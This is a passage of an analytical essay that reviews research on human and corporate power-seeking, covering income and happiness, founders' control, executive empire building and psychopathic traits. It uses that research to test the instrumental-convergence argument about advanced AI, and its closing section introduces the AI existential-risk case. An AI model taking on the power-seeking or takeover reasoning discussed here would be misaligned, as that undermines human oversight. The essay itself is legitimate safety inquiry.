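Research on happiness gives the best evidence against a ceiling. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that happiness rose with income and then levelled off between $60,000 and $90,000. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income*, used more than a million reports from Americans about how they felt at that moment, and found that happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it. Each doubling of income therefore brings the same gain, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much happiness as going from $50,000 to $100,000, but takes twice as many dollars.

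The two sides then reanalysed the data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) and found that happiness did level off, but only among the least happy 20% of people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication, this group's happiness stopped rising at an income of $100,000. Happiness kept rising steadily for people in the middle, and for the happiest group it rose faster above $100,000 than below. *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (2013) compared rich and poor countries, and rich and poor people within countries, and found no satiation point in either comparison.

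A want that follows a logarithm never runs out, but it does make an agent cautious. Suppose a person earning $100,000 a year cares only about expected happiness, and happiness follows the logarithm of income at every level. A gamble offers one chance in ten of multiplying this income by M, and nine chances in ten of cutting it to a third. The person accepts if

0.1 × ln M > 0.9 × ln 3

The right side is about 0.989. If M is 1,000, the left side is 0.69, so the person turns down a one in ten chance of $100 million a year. If M is 20,000, the left side is 0.990, so the person barely accepts the same chance of $2 billion a year. If happiness stopped rising at $1 million a year, the left side could never exceed 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23, and no prize would be large enough. Without a ceiling, a large enough prize can justify even a very risky attempt to gain it, so whether wants stop or only diminish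 slowly could be important for an agent with a chance of an enormous gain.

For people this is only an illustration, because it extends the pattern far beyond the incomes of almost everyone in the surveys. Being cheerful may also help people earn more, in which case money doesn't explain all of the link between income and happiness. People don't always want what would make them happier. Someone choosing by the logarithm would have picked the $100 billion lottery, but most of Bain's respondents didn't, perhaps because they expected great wealth to make them miserable.

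### Freedom from others and influence over them

People who have enough money might still want other kinds of power. Pikulina and Tergiman (2019), in *Preferences for Power*, quote the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who thought that moderately comfortable people pursue power rather than wealth. If he was right, having enough money would only change what ambitious people compete for.

A high position offers both influence over others and autonomy, meaning freedom from other people's influence. Psychologists compared these two attractions in nine studies across Europe, the United States and India. They found that people's desire for power depended on whether they experienced power as autonomy, and that experiencing it as influence did not predict the desire. Gaining autonomy also reduced this desire, while gaining influence did not.

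Experiments suggest that people want some control over their lives and will accept either power or choice as a source of it. The Association for Psychological Science's *We've Got to Have It Under Control* describes one in which volunteers deprived of choice aspired more to powerful positions than volunteers given choice. In another, people who had been thinking about being powerless were willing to drive further or wait longer to use a store with fifteen options instead of three.

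Autonomy is a modest goal, because one person can usually have it without taking it from anyone else. Savings, a secure job and courts that protect people from interference supply much of it. But in a more dangerous place, someone who expects rivals to attack may not feel free until those rivals are powerless, and would then have a reason to seek a great deal of influence.

Some people also enjoy influence for its own sake. To measure this, Pikulina and Tergiman put people in pairs who would each receive $12.30. One member of the pair could give up part of this money for the right to set the other's payment anywhere from nothing to $16.30. Some players might have paid because they wanted the other person to receive a particular sum, so the researchers later offered the same outcomes as fixed options, with no power to set the amount. About 28% of players had paid for the power but would pay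 nothing for the outcome alone. Including those who also cared about how much the other person received, about 36% valued power in itself. This preference almost disappeared when the money went to a charity instead of another player, or when a computer picked the sum at random.

Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, studied the desire for power in 1,800 people in six countries. For each participant, they looked for two ways of dividing money between two strangers that the participant liked equally well. They then asked whether the participant would pay to choose between the two or would leave the choice to someone else. Among the 1,514 people for whom they found such a pair, 41.4% would pay to choose, 39.8% would pay nothing, and 18.8% would pay to avoid choosing. The choice was private, so a wish to impress others can't explain why people would pay to make it.

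Those who would pay to choose also cared less about equality and were more supportive of rule by a strong leader or the army. But the stakes were tiny. On average they would give up 8.2% of their 2,000 points, or about 14 pence.

In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) let people choose how much power to buy, for up to $2. They often bought a wider range of options than they used, and many paid as much to control another player's worthless points as to control real money. The most common type, 37% of the sample, sometimes raised and sometimes lowered their partner's earnings, and bought the most power that they didn't use. Unlike Gomez-Martinez and Herz, Gidseg found very few people who disliked power.

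These experiments are evidence against the idea that people want power only for the autonomy it brings, because some players paid for power that gave them no extra control over their own lives. The earlier studies may still be right about what drives most ambition for high positions, and a large minority of people may also want influence for its own sake. The experiments can't show whether this desire has a limit, because players could spend no more than a couple of dollars on power and couldn't use what they bought to gain more.

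The desire for status is harder to satisfy than the desire for autonomy or comfort, because status is relative. If two neighbours each want to be richer than the other, no sum of money will satisfy both. Pikulina and Tergiman note that researchers also treat power as relative to the power of others. How far the desire for status drives someone depends on whom they compare themselves with. A person who wants to be the most respected doctor in a small town can succeed and then relax, but a person who wants to be the most powerful in the world has to overtake everyone and then stay ahead of them.

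### The people who want the most

The typical person may matter less here than the minority with very large wants. Fewer than a quarter of the people in the 33-country survey chose $100 billion. But if a quarter of a population had unlimited wants, and each of them were four times as likely as other people to compete for a powerful post, they would make up 57% of the competitors. The factor of four is invented, but the example shows how unlimited wants could be common among people who seek high office even if only a minority of the population has them.

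Choosing $100 billion in a questionnaire is weak evidence of such a drive, because the choice takes no effort and a person who would accept a fortune may not work an extra hour for one. The survey could also miss people who want power but have little interest in wealth. It offered respondents money for an ideal life but not the chance to run a government or command an army, which might have tempted someone content with $10 million much more.

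People who want power don't always get it, either. *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it* (2023) states its main finding in its title. Cynics believe that other people are selfish and can't be relied on, and the paper suggests they may want power partly to avoid depending on others. Gaining a high position usually takes help, and people are less likely to help someone who distrusts them.

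## Founders and small-business owners who choose not to grow

Few people can ever choose whether to take $100 billion, but any business owner can try to expand. People often describe firms as driven to grow, and an owner who wanted money or influence would have good reasons to pursue growth, since a larger firm usually brings more profit, more employees to direct and more sway with suppliers and officials. Owners also decide whether to expand their own firms, whereas salaried managers expand firms that mostly belong to other people.

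### What new owners say they want

*What Do Small Businesses Do?* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2011) uses an American survey of people starting businesses. In autumn 2005 interviewers screened 31,845 people and found 1,214 who were starting a firm, expected to own at least part of it and did not yet have it running. They questioned these people in detail in 2006 and followed up each year for four years.

Respondents chose between two statements about the future size of their business. 24% chose "I want this new business to be as large as possible", and the rest preferred a size they could manage alone or with a few key employees. The question had no middle option, so someone who hoped for 50 employees had to pick an answer that didn't fit. But respondents also forecast how many people they would employ after five years, and the median was four. A quarter expected ten or more, and a tenth expected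 29 or more. Few planned to innovate either. About 15% expected to develop their own technology or procedures, and 26% expected research and development to be a major priority.

The survey also recorded, in people's own words, up to two reasons why they were starting the business. About half gave a non-financial reason, such as being their own boss, setting their own hours or enjoying the work. 41% cited a good idea or a new product and 34% cited income, while fewer than 4% said they lacked other job options. Hurst and Pugsley's non-financial category is rather loose because it includes "job security/financial independence", but few people gave that answer. People who cited an idea or product were about eight percentage points more likely to want a large firm than people who cited non-financial reasons.

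These answers fit the earlier finding that people who want power often want autonomy. For an owner who values independence, growth can reduce it, because employees need supervision and lenders and partners expect a say in decisions. Power helps with most goals, but a bigger company doesn't much help an owner who wants to answer to nobody and finish work early.

Most firms did stay small. Another survey followed American firms founded in 2004, and Hurst and Pugsley looked at the 2,617 that survived to 2008. Between 2005 and 2008, 42% of them added staff, but only about 4% added more than ten people.

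### Unwilling or unable to grow

People who know they could never run a large firm may say they don't want one. They weren't reacting to their firms' failure to grow, because the first survey took place before that could have happened, but they could still have been anticipating failure. Four years later, 162 of them had revenue from the same business, and 28% of this group had originally wanted the largest possible firm. So most of the people who kept a business going hadn't wanted the largest possible firm either, although keeping a business going takes less skill than building a large one.

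Hurst and Pugsley cite research suggesting that the median owner earns less over time than he or she would in a job. Owners hide some income from the tax authorities, and correcting for this shrinks the gap but doesn't seem to close it. Owners may be accepting lower pay in return for independence, much as some scientists do for the freedom to publish. Or they may have overestimated how well their businesses would do.

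Some owners may also stay small because their kind of work gains little from size. A dentist or plumber sells mainly their own skill, and a second dentist does not make the first one much more productive. Hurst and Pugsley found that two-thirds of small American firms were in 40 of 294 industries, most of which involve this kind of work. The economist John Haltiwanger, in a comment published with the paper, thought they overstated this. Big firms operate in the same industries, and the average accountant works for a firm with more than 15,000 employees. A firm's detailed industry accounts for only 12% of the variation in whether it has fewer than 20 employees.

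If their industry doesn't force most owners to stay small, the remaining explanations are choice, ability and luck. Haltiwanger put more weight on ability and luck. In the standard economic models, productive firms grow while unproductive ones stay small or close, and Haltiwanger pointed out that unprofitable businesses do close, even if their owners like being their own boss. He also doubted that a small sample of people starting businesses was representative. Hurst and Pugsley consider the standard models incomplete, because people already differ in how much they want their businesses to grow before their talent or luck has had time to show. Government policy may also play a part, since some American subsidies are available only to firms below a certain size, which gives owners a reason to stay under the limit.

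The survey therefore supports only the claim that many skilled people, including lawyers and doctors, start a business without planning to make it large. Nobody asked them whether they would accept a large one if someone else did the extra work.

Haltiwanger's other objection concerned the minority who do grow. In the industries where small firms cluster, new firms and firms growing by more than 20% a year accounted for over 80% of job creation. The typical owner may be content with four employees, but most new jobs, and the influence they bring, go to firms with atypical owners.

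### Wealth or control

Founders who want a large company usually need other people's money and skills. Wasserman (2008), in *The founder's dilemma*, argues that people start businesses both to make money and to control their own companies, and that these goals are largely incompatible. Co-founders, senior staff and investors all want shares or a say in decisions. A founder who gives them more tends to build a more valuable company, but often loses the top job to a professional manager. Wasserman calls this a choice between being "rich" and being "king".

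*The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (Wasserman, 2017) describes both founders who gave up control of their companies and founders who kept it. Lew Cirne founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997 and gave investors three of the five seats on its board. The board then replaced him with a more experienced chief executive, who sold the company for $375 million in 2006. Cirne admitted that he could never have achieved this himself, but he regretted the decisions that had led to his replacement. The founder of Steria, a computer services company, resisted taking on co-founders, refused outside investment and did not offer shares to potential employees. He remained chief executive, and the company grew much more slowly.

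Cirne later started another company, New Relic. This time he funded it himself for as long as he could, kept control of the board and stayed on as chief executive, even at the expense of the company's value. His ability had presumably not declined, and he had more experience of building a company. He seems to have become more willing to give up money for control, perhaps because additional money mattered less to him after the sale.

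Wasserman tested the trade-off more widely using survey data collected between 2005 and 2012 from 6,130 American technology and life-science start-ups. Each firm received a control score from 0 to 2, with one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held more than half the board seats. A founder was chief executive in 49% of the firms, and insiders had a board majority in 21%. Wasserman measured a firm's value mainly by its valuation at the latest round of investment, before adding the new money.

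Wasserman reports that each extra point of founder control reduced a firm's value by 17.1% to 22.0%. These percentages are calculated from log differences of 0.158 and 0.199, and strictly they are how much more a firm is worth with one point less. One point more reduces its value by about 15% (1 − e^(−0.158)) to 18% (1 − e^(−0.199)). A firm worth $10 million with no founder control would then be worth about $8.2–8.5 million with one point and $6.7–7.3 million with two.

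The trade-off was clear in firms from their third year onwards but not detectable in younger firms. Wasserman's explanation is that founders are often better suited to developing the first product than to running the sales, finance and staff of a larger company.

### What founders want control for

A founder who wants control only to make the company more valuable should hand over as soon as someone else could run the company better. A founder who understands this and stays anyway must want something besides the company's value, such as authority for its own sake, independence, or the chance to build the product in a particular way. In the last case, control is still an instrumental goal, but it serves a final goal that the investors don't share.

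Founders who step aside may still want power. They give up control of one company, but they may gain a great deal of money, which is also a form of power and has far more uses. Someone with $100 million can do more in the world than someone who runs a struggling software firm. The thesis that capable agents seek power doesn't imply which of these a founder should choose, and Tarsney's definition may provide no way to rank them.

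Whether keeping control makes founders poorer is also uncertain, because Wasserman measured the value of the company, not the founder's share of it. Suppose a founder owns half of a firm worth $8.5 million, a stake of $4.25 million, and could hand over control to make the firm worth $10 million. If the deal reduced the founder's stake to 45%, it would be worth $4.5 million, a gain of $250,000. If the deal reduced the stake to 40%, it would be worth $4 million, a loss of $250,000.

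Many founders don't make the choice themselves. According to *Do You Want To Be Rich* (2016), a summary of Wasserman's research, almost half of founding chief executives have lost the position within four years, and three-quarters of those were fired. Because other people removed them, their loss of power is little evidence of how much power they wanted.

### Weak firms and unwilling investors

Wasserman recognizes that a firm's low value could also be a cause of its founder's control, and not only a result. Investors want board seats in promising firms, so founders of weak firms may keep control because nobody offered to buy control from them.

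About half of the firms answered the survey more than once, so Wasserman could compare each of these firms with itself at different times. This rules out explanations based on lasting differences between firms, such as a less able founder or a poor initial idea. But it can't rule out changes in a firm's prospects. If a start-up wins a major customer, its value rises, and new investors may take over the board. The founder's control then falls as the firm's value rises, even if the new board contributed nothing.

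Wasserman also got similar results when comparing firms that were alike in their founders' experience, industry, location and other characteristics. This accounts only for differences the survey measured, and only 10–20% of the companies invited each year responded.

*Do Founders Control Start-Up Firms That Go Public?* (Broughman and Fried, 2018) examines companies that investors clearly wanted. All of them had raised venture capital, which is investment in young firms in return for shares and usually considerable control. In a random sample of 652 that later sold shares to the public, 41% had a founder as chief executive at the time of the sale. In only about 7%, that founder also held at least 30% of the votes, counting any co-founders' shares. Three years later the figure was 2.5%. A founder who has just received a first investment has about a 0.4% chance of taking the firm public and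 keeping both the job and that much voting power for three years.

Broughman and Fried found no sign that founder control was more common where investors had earned the most, and in some of their models higher returns went with less founder control. This counts against the view that control was a reward for the best founders. A lack of investor interest can't explain the pattern, since investors had backed all of these firms.

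Founders who had started a company before were an exception to the trade-off in Wasserman's data. They kept more control, and their firms were also more valuable. Experience may give them a stronger position when they bargain with investors. If so, more capable founders can keep more power with less loss in their firms' value, and we shouldn't expect the trade-off to restrain them as much as it restrains beginners.

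### Founders who kept both

Some founders of large technology companies have become very rich without giving up control, usually through dual-class shares, which give some owners many more votes than their financial stake would. Elon Musk holds nearly 85% of the votes at SpaceX, which went public in 2026, and the founders of Google's parent company, Alphabet, have a similar arrangement. In *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) defend such structures, arguing that a strong owner stops hired managers from running a company for their own benefit. Critics worry that a founder who sells most of their stake but keeps the votes can make bad decisions while other shareholders bear most of the cost.

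Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes a single share in the AI company Anthropic that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to profits. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the share. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity in Anthropic, and the share lets them do so without losing those votes. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the extra votes were meant to help protect the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. A separate trust limits the founders' control by electing a majority of the board.

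These arrangements are becoming more common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with dual-class shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

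This doesn't show that founder control makes companies perform better. Founders can demand extra votes most easily when investors are competing to buy in, so the companies with dual-class shares may have been unusually promising to begin with. For the same reason, these founders did not have to choose between wealth and control as Cirne did, and most took both.

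## Executives of large companies: expansion, the quiet life and ruthless traits

Most chief executives, unlike founders who kept control of their companies, own little of the business they run. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) cites a sample of large American public companies in which 90% of chief executives owned less than 5% of the company. An executive who expands such a company gains staff, a larger budget and more influence, and if the expansion loses money, the shareholders bear most of the loss. If competent people expand their power whenever they risk little by doing so, these executives should expand their companies.

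Economists have disagreed about what executives do with this freedom. Michael Jensen thought managers with money to spare would use it to build empires. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that managers whose jobs became safer seemed to prefer a quiet life.

### Spare cash and empire building

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) argued that managers have reasons to make a company larger than its shareholders would want. Growth increases managers' power by putting more resources under their control, and their pay tends to rise with sales. Rewarding middle managers with promotions adds to the pressure to expand, because the company needs new posts to promote them into.

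Jensen expected the problem to be worst in companies with a lot of free cash flow, the money left after funding every project worth more than its capital costs. Suppose a company has $100 million to invest but only $60 million of worthwhile projects. Shareholders would be better off if managers paid out the other $40 million, but then managers would control less money. They would also have to raise more sooner from lenders or investors, who would examine their plans.

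Jensen cites a study of 12 large American companies by Gordon Donaldson, who concluded that their managers were trying to maximize "corporate wealth" rather than the value of the firm. Corporate wealth meant the cash, credit and other purchasing power available to them for whatever strategy they chose. Instrumental convergence predicts this sort of behaviour.

Jensen's main example was the oil industry. The price of crude oil rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which made oil companies very profitable. People then used less oil, and the industry had too much capacity. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28% of the total for the 200 firms in a business magazine's survey. Jensen thought they should have shrunk and paid the money out. Instead they kept exploring for oil, although they got back an estimated 90 cents to less than 60 cents for each dollar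 spent. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment.

A desire for bigger companies would explain this spending, but so would a mistaken belief that oil prices would keep rising. Jensen also points out that cutting back threatens the careers of everyone on the cancelled projects, so they resist. Some of what looks like empire building may be people trying to keep the positions they already have.

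Jensen proposed external checks on managers. Managers can break a promise to pay dividends, but if they fail to repay a debt, the lenders can take the company to bankruptcy court. A company that wastes money also becomes a target for raiders, investors who buy enough shares to take control and replace the managers. The threat of a takeover was enough to make the oil companies Phillips and Unocal reorganize. Arco reorganized voluntarily, and the three companies' shareholders gained $6.6 billion in total. In *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, Stulz (2025) credits Jensen with helping to make the governance of American firms more efficient. Executives since the 1980s may therefore have had less freedom to build empires than the ones Jensen described.

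### What managers did when takeovers became harder

To learn what executives want, Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for a check on them that weakened for reasons outside the company. Comparing strictly and loosely supervised companies would not have been enough, because the companies probably differ in other ways too. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed "business combination" laws. For three to five years after a raider bought a large stake in a company, these laws stopped the raider from merging with it or selling its assets, unless the board had agreed beforehand. Raiders often paid for a takeover by selling parts of the company, so the delay made hostile takeovers harder to finance.

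A state's law protects companies incorporated there, wherever their factories are. For example, two factories in New York might be owned by different companies, one incorporated in Delaware and the other in California. Both factories depend on New York's economy, but when Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the Delaware company's managers gained protection. If wages then rose by 3% in that company's factory and by 2% in the other, we would attribute the extra percentage point to the law. Bertrand and Mullainathan made comparisons of this kind using data on the factories of about 1,000 companies from 1976 to 1995.

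| Outcome | Change after a law | Average level |
|---|---|---|
| Wages of production workers | up about 1.3% | $7.60 an hour |
| Wages of office staff | up about 4% | – |
| Number of office staff | up about 9–12% | – |
| Chance that a firm closes or sells a factory | down about 2 percentage points | 9% a year |
| Chance that a factory is newly built or bought | down about 2 percentage points | 6.5% a year |
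| Size of the company | no clear change | 12 factories |
| Productivity rank within the industry | down about 1 percentile | – |
| Return on capital | down about 0.8 percentage points | 21% |

Once managers were safe from takeover, they opened fewer factories and also closed fewer, and their companies stayed about the same size. If fear of takeover had been holding back empire builders, they should have opened more. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that these managers were avoiding difficult work. Closing a factory means layoffs and perhaps a fight with a union, while opening one may mean learning a new industry and upsetting the balance of power among colleagues. Managers may have paid higher wages to avoid conflict with workers. Productivity fell, so the raises did not pay for themselves through better work.

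The only sign of active empire building they found was the larger, better-paid office staff. Adding assistants and advisers gives an executive some status and influence, but it is a modest ambition for someone who could be buying competitors.

A quiet life can still involve seeking power, because executives often worked hard to get these laws. Executives at the bus company Greyhound all but wrote Arizona's. *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments* (Karpoff and Wittry, 2013) describes how an oil company announced in July 1987 that it planned to buy shares in Boeing. Within two weeks, the state of Washington had held a special legislative session and passed a law to protect Boeing. The paper also cites a count of 49 such laws, in 23 states, that particular companies had promoted. The executives behind this lobbying wanted to keep their power and were good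 at keeping it. If Bertrand and Mullainathan are right, though, most protected managers did not then use their security to gain more power. This resembles the earlier finding that people want power mainly for autonomy.

### Doubts about the takeover laws

The quiet-life result depends on the laws having made managers safer. In *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (2018), Karpoff and Wittry note that at least 78 later papers used the same kind of law to study how companies behave when managers have more protection, and they argue that many of these comparisons are misleading.

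One problem is that 38 states had passed an earlier set of takeover laws, which gave managers very strong protection until the Supreme Court struck down one of them in 1982. Massachusetts had such a law from 1976 and passed its business combination law in 1989. A researcher with data starting in 1976 would treat the whole period before 1989 as unprotected, although managers had the strongest protection for about half of it. If investment fell after 1989, we couldn't tell whether this was because managers were safer than in the mid-1980s or less safe than in the late 1970s.

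Many managers also had other defences. Some states had laws supporting the "poison pill", which makes a takeover very expensive by letting existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply. Share prices fell by about 1.1% on average when states passed poison pill laws, compared with 0.5% for business combination laws, so investors may have thought poison pills mattered more. At least 15% of the companies in a large database had adopted their own defences before their state passed a business combination law. Others had lobbied for the law, so they did not come under it by chance.

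Karpoff and Wittry repeated tests from eight earlier studies, covering seven outcomes such as profitability, investment and debt. Business combination laws at first appeared to affect all seven. When Karpoff and Wittry accounted for other takeover laws, court decisions and lobbying, the effect was no longer statistically significant for four outcomes, including profitability and investment. Other takeover laws were still associated with lower profits, so protection from takeovers may well make managers less efficient. The tests used company accounts and did not revisit Bertrand and Mullainathan's factory data on wages, openings and closures.

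Baker (2025), in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, however, used newer statistical methods and found little evidence that the laws consistently affected what firms did. Corporate lawyers had long argued that the laws wouldn't change firms' behaviour, because managers could already defend against takeovers once courts had approved the poison pill.

If Baker is right, the laws don't show what managers do when they become safer, because managers didn't become much safer. That would remove the best evidence for the quiet life without providing any for empire building. Bertrand and Mullainathan's own figures also show that companies were about 1.7 percentage points more likely than usual to open or buy a factory in the year before a law, so they may already have been changing for other reasons. The lack of growth in company size is still some evidence against Jensen's view,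 but it is weaker evidence that managers were content than it first seems.

### Costly acquisitions

Buying another company is the quickest way for an executive to gain control of more people and money. The change in a company's share price when it announces an acquisition roughly indicates whether investors expect the deal to benefit its shareholders. *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz, 2005) reports that shareholders of the buying companies lost $240 billion around such announcements between 1998 and 2001, or 12 cents for every dollar spent. Over the whole of the 1980s they lost $7 billion, or 1.6 cents per dollar. These figures imply that companies spent about $2 trillion on acquisitions in those four years, compared with about $440 billion in the 1980s.

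A buyer that overpays may only be transferring money to the seller's shareholders. In the 1980s sellers gained more than buyers lost, but Moeller and colleagues calculated that from 1998 to 2001 buyers' losses exceeded sellers' gains by $134 billion. Investors apparently thought the later deals destroyed value overall.

However, a small number of deals by companies with extremely high share prices caused the huge total loss. Without them, the buyers' shareholders would have gained. NBER's *Big Firms Lose Value in Acquisitions*, a summary of related work by the same researchers, reports that buyers of private companies did well on average, while buyers of public companies lost 5.9 cents per dollar over 20 years. So a few executives made enormous bad purchases while many others made reasonable ones. Even the bad ones are hard to interpret, because when a highly valued company offers to pay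 with its own shares, investors may conclude that its managers think the shares are overpriced, and the price could then fall whatever the merits of the deal.

Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that studies of acquisitions inevitably include too many empire builders, because they leave out executives who never bought anything. This may explain why their results differ from those of an earlier study. That study found that investors reacted worst to acquisitions by managers with small stakes in their own firms, as Jensen's theory would suggest, while Bertrand and Mullainathan found little expansion by the average manager.

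Executives can also make bad acquisitions without wanting to build an empire. *Who makes acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2008) examined whether some of them are overconfident. Executives often receive options, which let them buy company shares at a fixed price until a certain date. Because so much of their wealth already depends on the company, cautious executives would usually use their options early, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classified executives as overconfident if they held their options until they were about to expire, as though sure the share price would keep rising.

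Overconfident executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition. If 10 in 100 other executives made an acquisition in a given year, about 15 in 100 overconfident ones would. The effect was largest for purchases outside the company's main business and for deals the company could pay for without outside financing. Investors also reacted worse to overconfident executives' bids.

Jensen would have expected spare cash to make the problem worse, but the motive here is different. Overconfident executives risked their own money on their companies, so they probably believed that their acquisitions would benefit shareholders. In terms of the first section's inequality, they overestimated the chance of success p or the prize B. Of two executives with the same desire for power, the one who judged deals more accurately would then expand less. Some of the most aggressive expansion by executives therefore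 comes from a lack of competence.

Empire building and the quiet life may also describe different managers. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2001) followed top managers as they moved between companies and found that individual managers noticeably affected investment, financing and organization. If managers differ this much, the average manager could be content to leave the company as it is while a minority buys as many other companies as it can afford.

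### Disagreeable people at work

Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the link between competence and power-seeking. We can also examine it from the other direction, by asking whether people who are more willing to advance at others' expense are better at getting power or at the work that comes with it. If ruthlessness gave people a large advantage, competition for senior posts would tend to fill them with the people least restrained by internalized norms.

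Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, tested this by contacting former American students about 14 years after they had completed personality questionnaires as undergraduates or at business school. In the first study, 457 people described their influence over decisions, their control over subordinates and their rank. The second study had 214 people and added ratings from 540 of their coworkers.

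Disagreeable students did not go on to have more power than other students. For each trait, the table shows how many standard deviations of additional power were associated with a score one standard deviation higher.

| Trait as a student | First study (95% interval) | Second study (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreeableness | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.15) |
| Extraversion | 0.25 (0.16 to 0.34) | 0.24 (0.11 to 0.37) |

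These intervals are consistent with a small advantage or a small disadvantage from being disagreeable. Anderson and colleagues also checked whether the trait helped men more than women, or helped people in more combative workplaces, and found no sign of either.

The coworkers' ratings suggest an explanation. People who intimidated others had somewhat more power (a correlation of 0.21), and so did people who were generous and helpful (0.36). Disagreeable people were more intimidating but less generous. In the study's model, their intimidation raised their power by about 0.11 standard deviations and their lack of generosity lowered it by about 0.16, so the effects roughly cancelled out. Someone who frightens colleagues may get their way in a meeting, but those colleagues will be less inclined to help later.

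Political behaviour, such as building alliances with influential people, had the strongest link with power (0.49), and competence at the job came close (0.45). Cultivating influence thus seems to work, and it doesn't require being nasty. But the researchers measured this behaviour at the same time as power, and having power makes it easier to build alliances. Coworkers who admired someone may also have rated them highly on everything.

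Among the 317 people whose university grades were available, those with better grades later had no more power at work, and if anything slightly less. But all of the participants had attended highly selective universities, and academic ability might matter more in a broader group.

### Psychopathic traits in leaders and investors

Disagreeableness is a fairly mild trait. Psychopathic traits, which include callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse, are closer to what people mean by ruthlessness. People have these traits to different degrees, and someone can score above average without having a disorder.

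*Shall we serve the dark lords?* (2019), a review by Landay, Harms and Credé, combined 92 datasets to test whether people with psychopathic traits were more likely to become leaders and whether they led well. According to Medical News Today, the traits were weakly correlated with becoming a leader and with being less effective as one. Peter Harms said that subordinates would still hate leaders with these traits, although the traits had no relationship with a company's profits.

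Psychopathic tendencies affected who became a leader differently for men and women. In a summary published by SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, Landay and Harms write that people penalize women for acting in stereotypically male ways. They think the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath, but conclude that organizations do not screen out men with these tendencies when choosing leaders. The screening by boards mentioned in the opening section may therefore not be very effective, at least for men.

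Psychopathic traits don't seem to help people in ordinary jobs either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples totaling 43,907 people. Job performance was consistently lower among people with more psychopathic traits, and among those higher in Machiavellianism, a cynical willingness to manipulate others.

Hedge funds invest large sums for wealthy clients and institutions, and their managers can make money without being liked, yet in one study managers high in psychopathic traits earned lower returns than average. *Hedge Fund Managers With Psychopathic Tendencies Make for Worse Investors* (ten Brinke, Kish and Keltner, 2017) scored the nonverbal behaviour of 101 managers in videotaped interviews for signs of psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic traits, and compared the scores with ten years of investment returns.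 Fortune (2017) gives the average return from 2005 to 2015 as 7.27%, and reports that managers high in psychopathic traits fell 0.88 percentage points short of it. If these are yearly figures, as they appear to be, $100 would have grown to about $202 with an average manager and $186 with a manager high in psychopathic traits.

This difference is large enough to matter to a pension fund, but the study covered only 101 managers, and an interview is a small sample of a person's behaviour. The study also measured only what managers earned for their clients. A manipulative manager could earn mediocre returns and still grow rich by persuading clients to hand over more money and pay high fees. Data on how much money the managers attracted and kept would be useful for studying power-seeking.

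Ten Brinke has found something similar among US senators, who need allies much as executives do. Senators whose behaviour suggested psychopathic traits were less likely to win co-sponsors for their bills, according to SPSP. Seeking influence therefore seems to help people get some posts, especially if they are sociable and good at making alliances, but ruthlessness adds little to their chances and doesn't clearly help them do the job.

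### The ruthless people these studies could miss

Very successful ruthless people may be missing from this research. Anderson and colleagues' first study excluded people who worked for themselves or in organizations with fewer than five employees, and about two-thirds of those emailed didn't take part. In the second study, participants chose which coworkers would rate them, so a skilled manipulator could have picked admirers or already charmed everyone. Steven Byrnes thinks only a small share of people lack the usual social restraint. If so, a sample of a few hundred would contain few of them. The studies could also miss ruthless people who failed badly, such as those in prison for fraud.

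Outcomes could also vary widely around an average of zero. Ruthless people might lose their jobs more often than others but also reach the very top more often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in ten is ruthless, and that three in every 1,000 ruthless people run a large company, compared with one in every 1,000 others. A quarter of these companies would then have a ruthless leader, even if ruthless people had no more power than others on average. A survey of a few hundred graduates would probably miss such a pattern.

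Anderson cautions that the findings do not directly apply to elections, where power works differently, but expects that politicians need allies too (Medical Xpress, 2020). It is also unclear whether disagreeable people are better at keeping power once they have it. Colleagues can hold back an unpleasant junior manager by refusing to help, but they have less choice once that manager controls their pay and promotion.

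## Corporations as goal-directed agents

A company can seek power even if its executives don't want more of it. Shareholders may demand growth, sales staff may work for commissions, and rivals may force the company to expand or close. A large company also has more money, expertise and working hours than any individual. If skill at pursuing goals led to unbounded power-seeking, large companies should be among the clearest examples. Katja Grace has used them to test the argument that advanced AI will lead to catastrophe.

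### The argument with companies in place of AI

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, begins by describing a common argument that AI poses an existential risk (x-risk), which includes the risk of human extinction. The argument's first claim is that AI systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human will probably pursue goals, because people want systems that get things done, training may produce goal-seeking by accident, and a system with conflicting goals has some reason to make them consistent.

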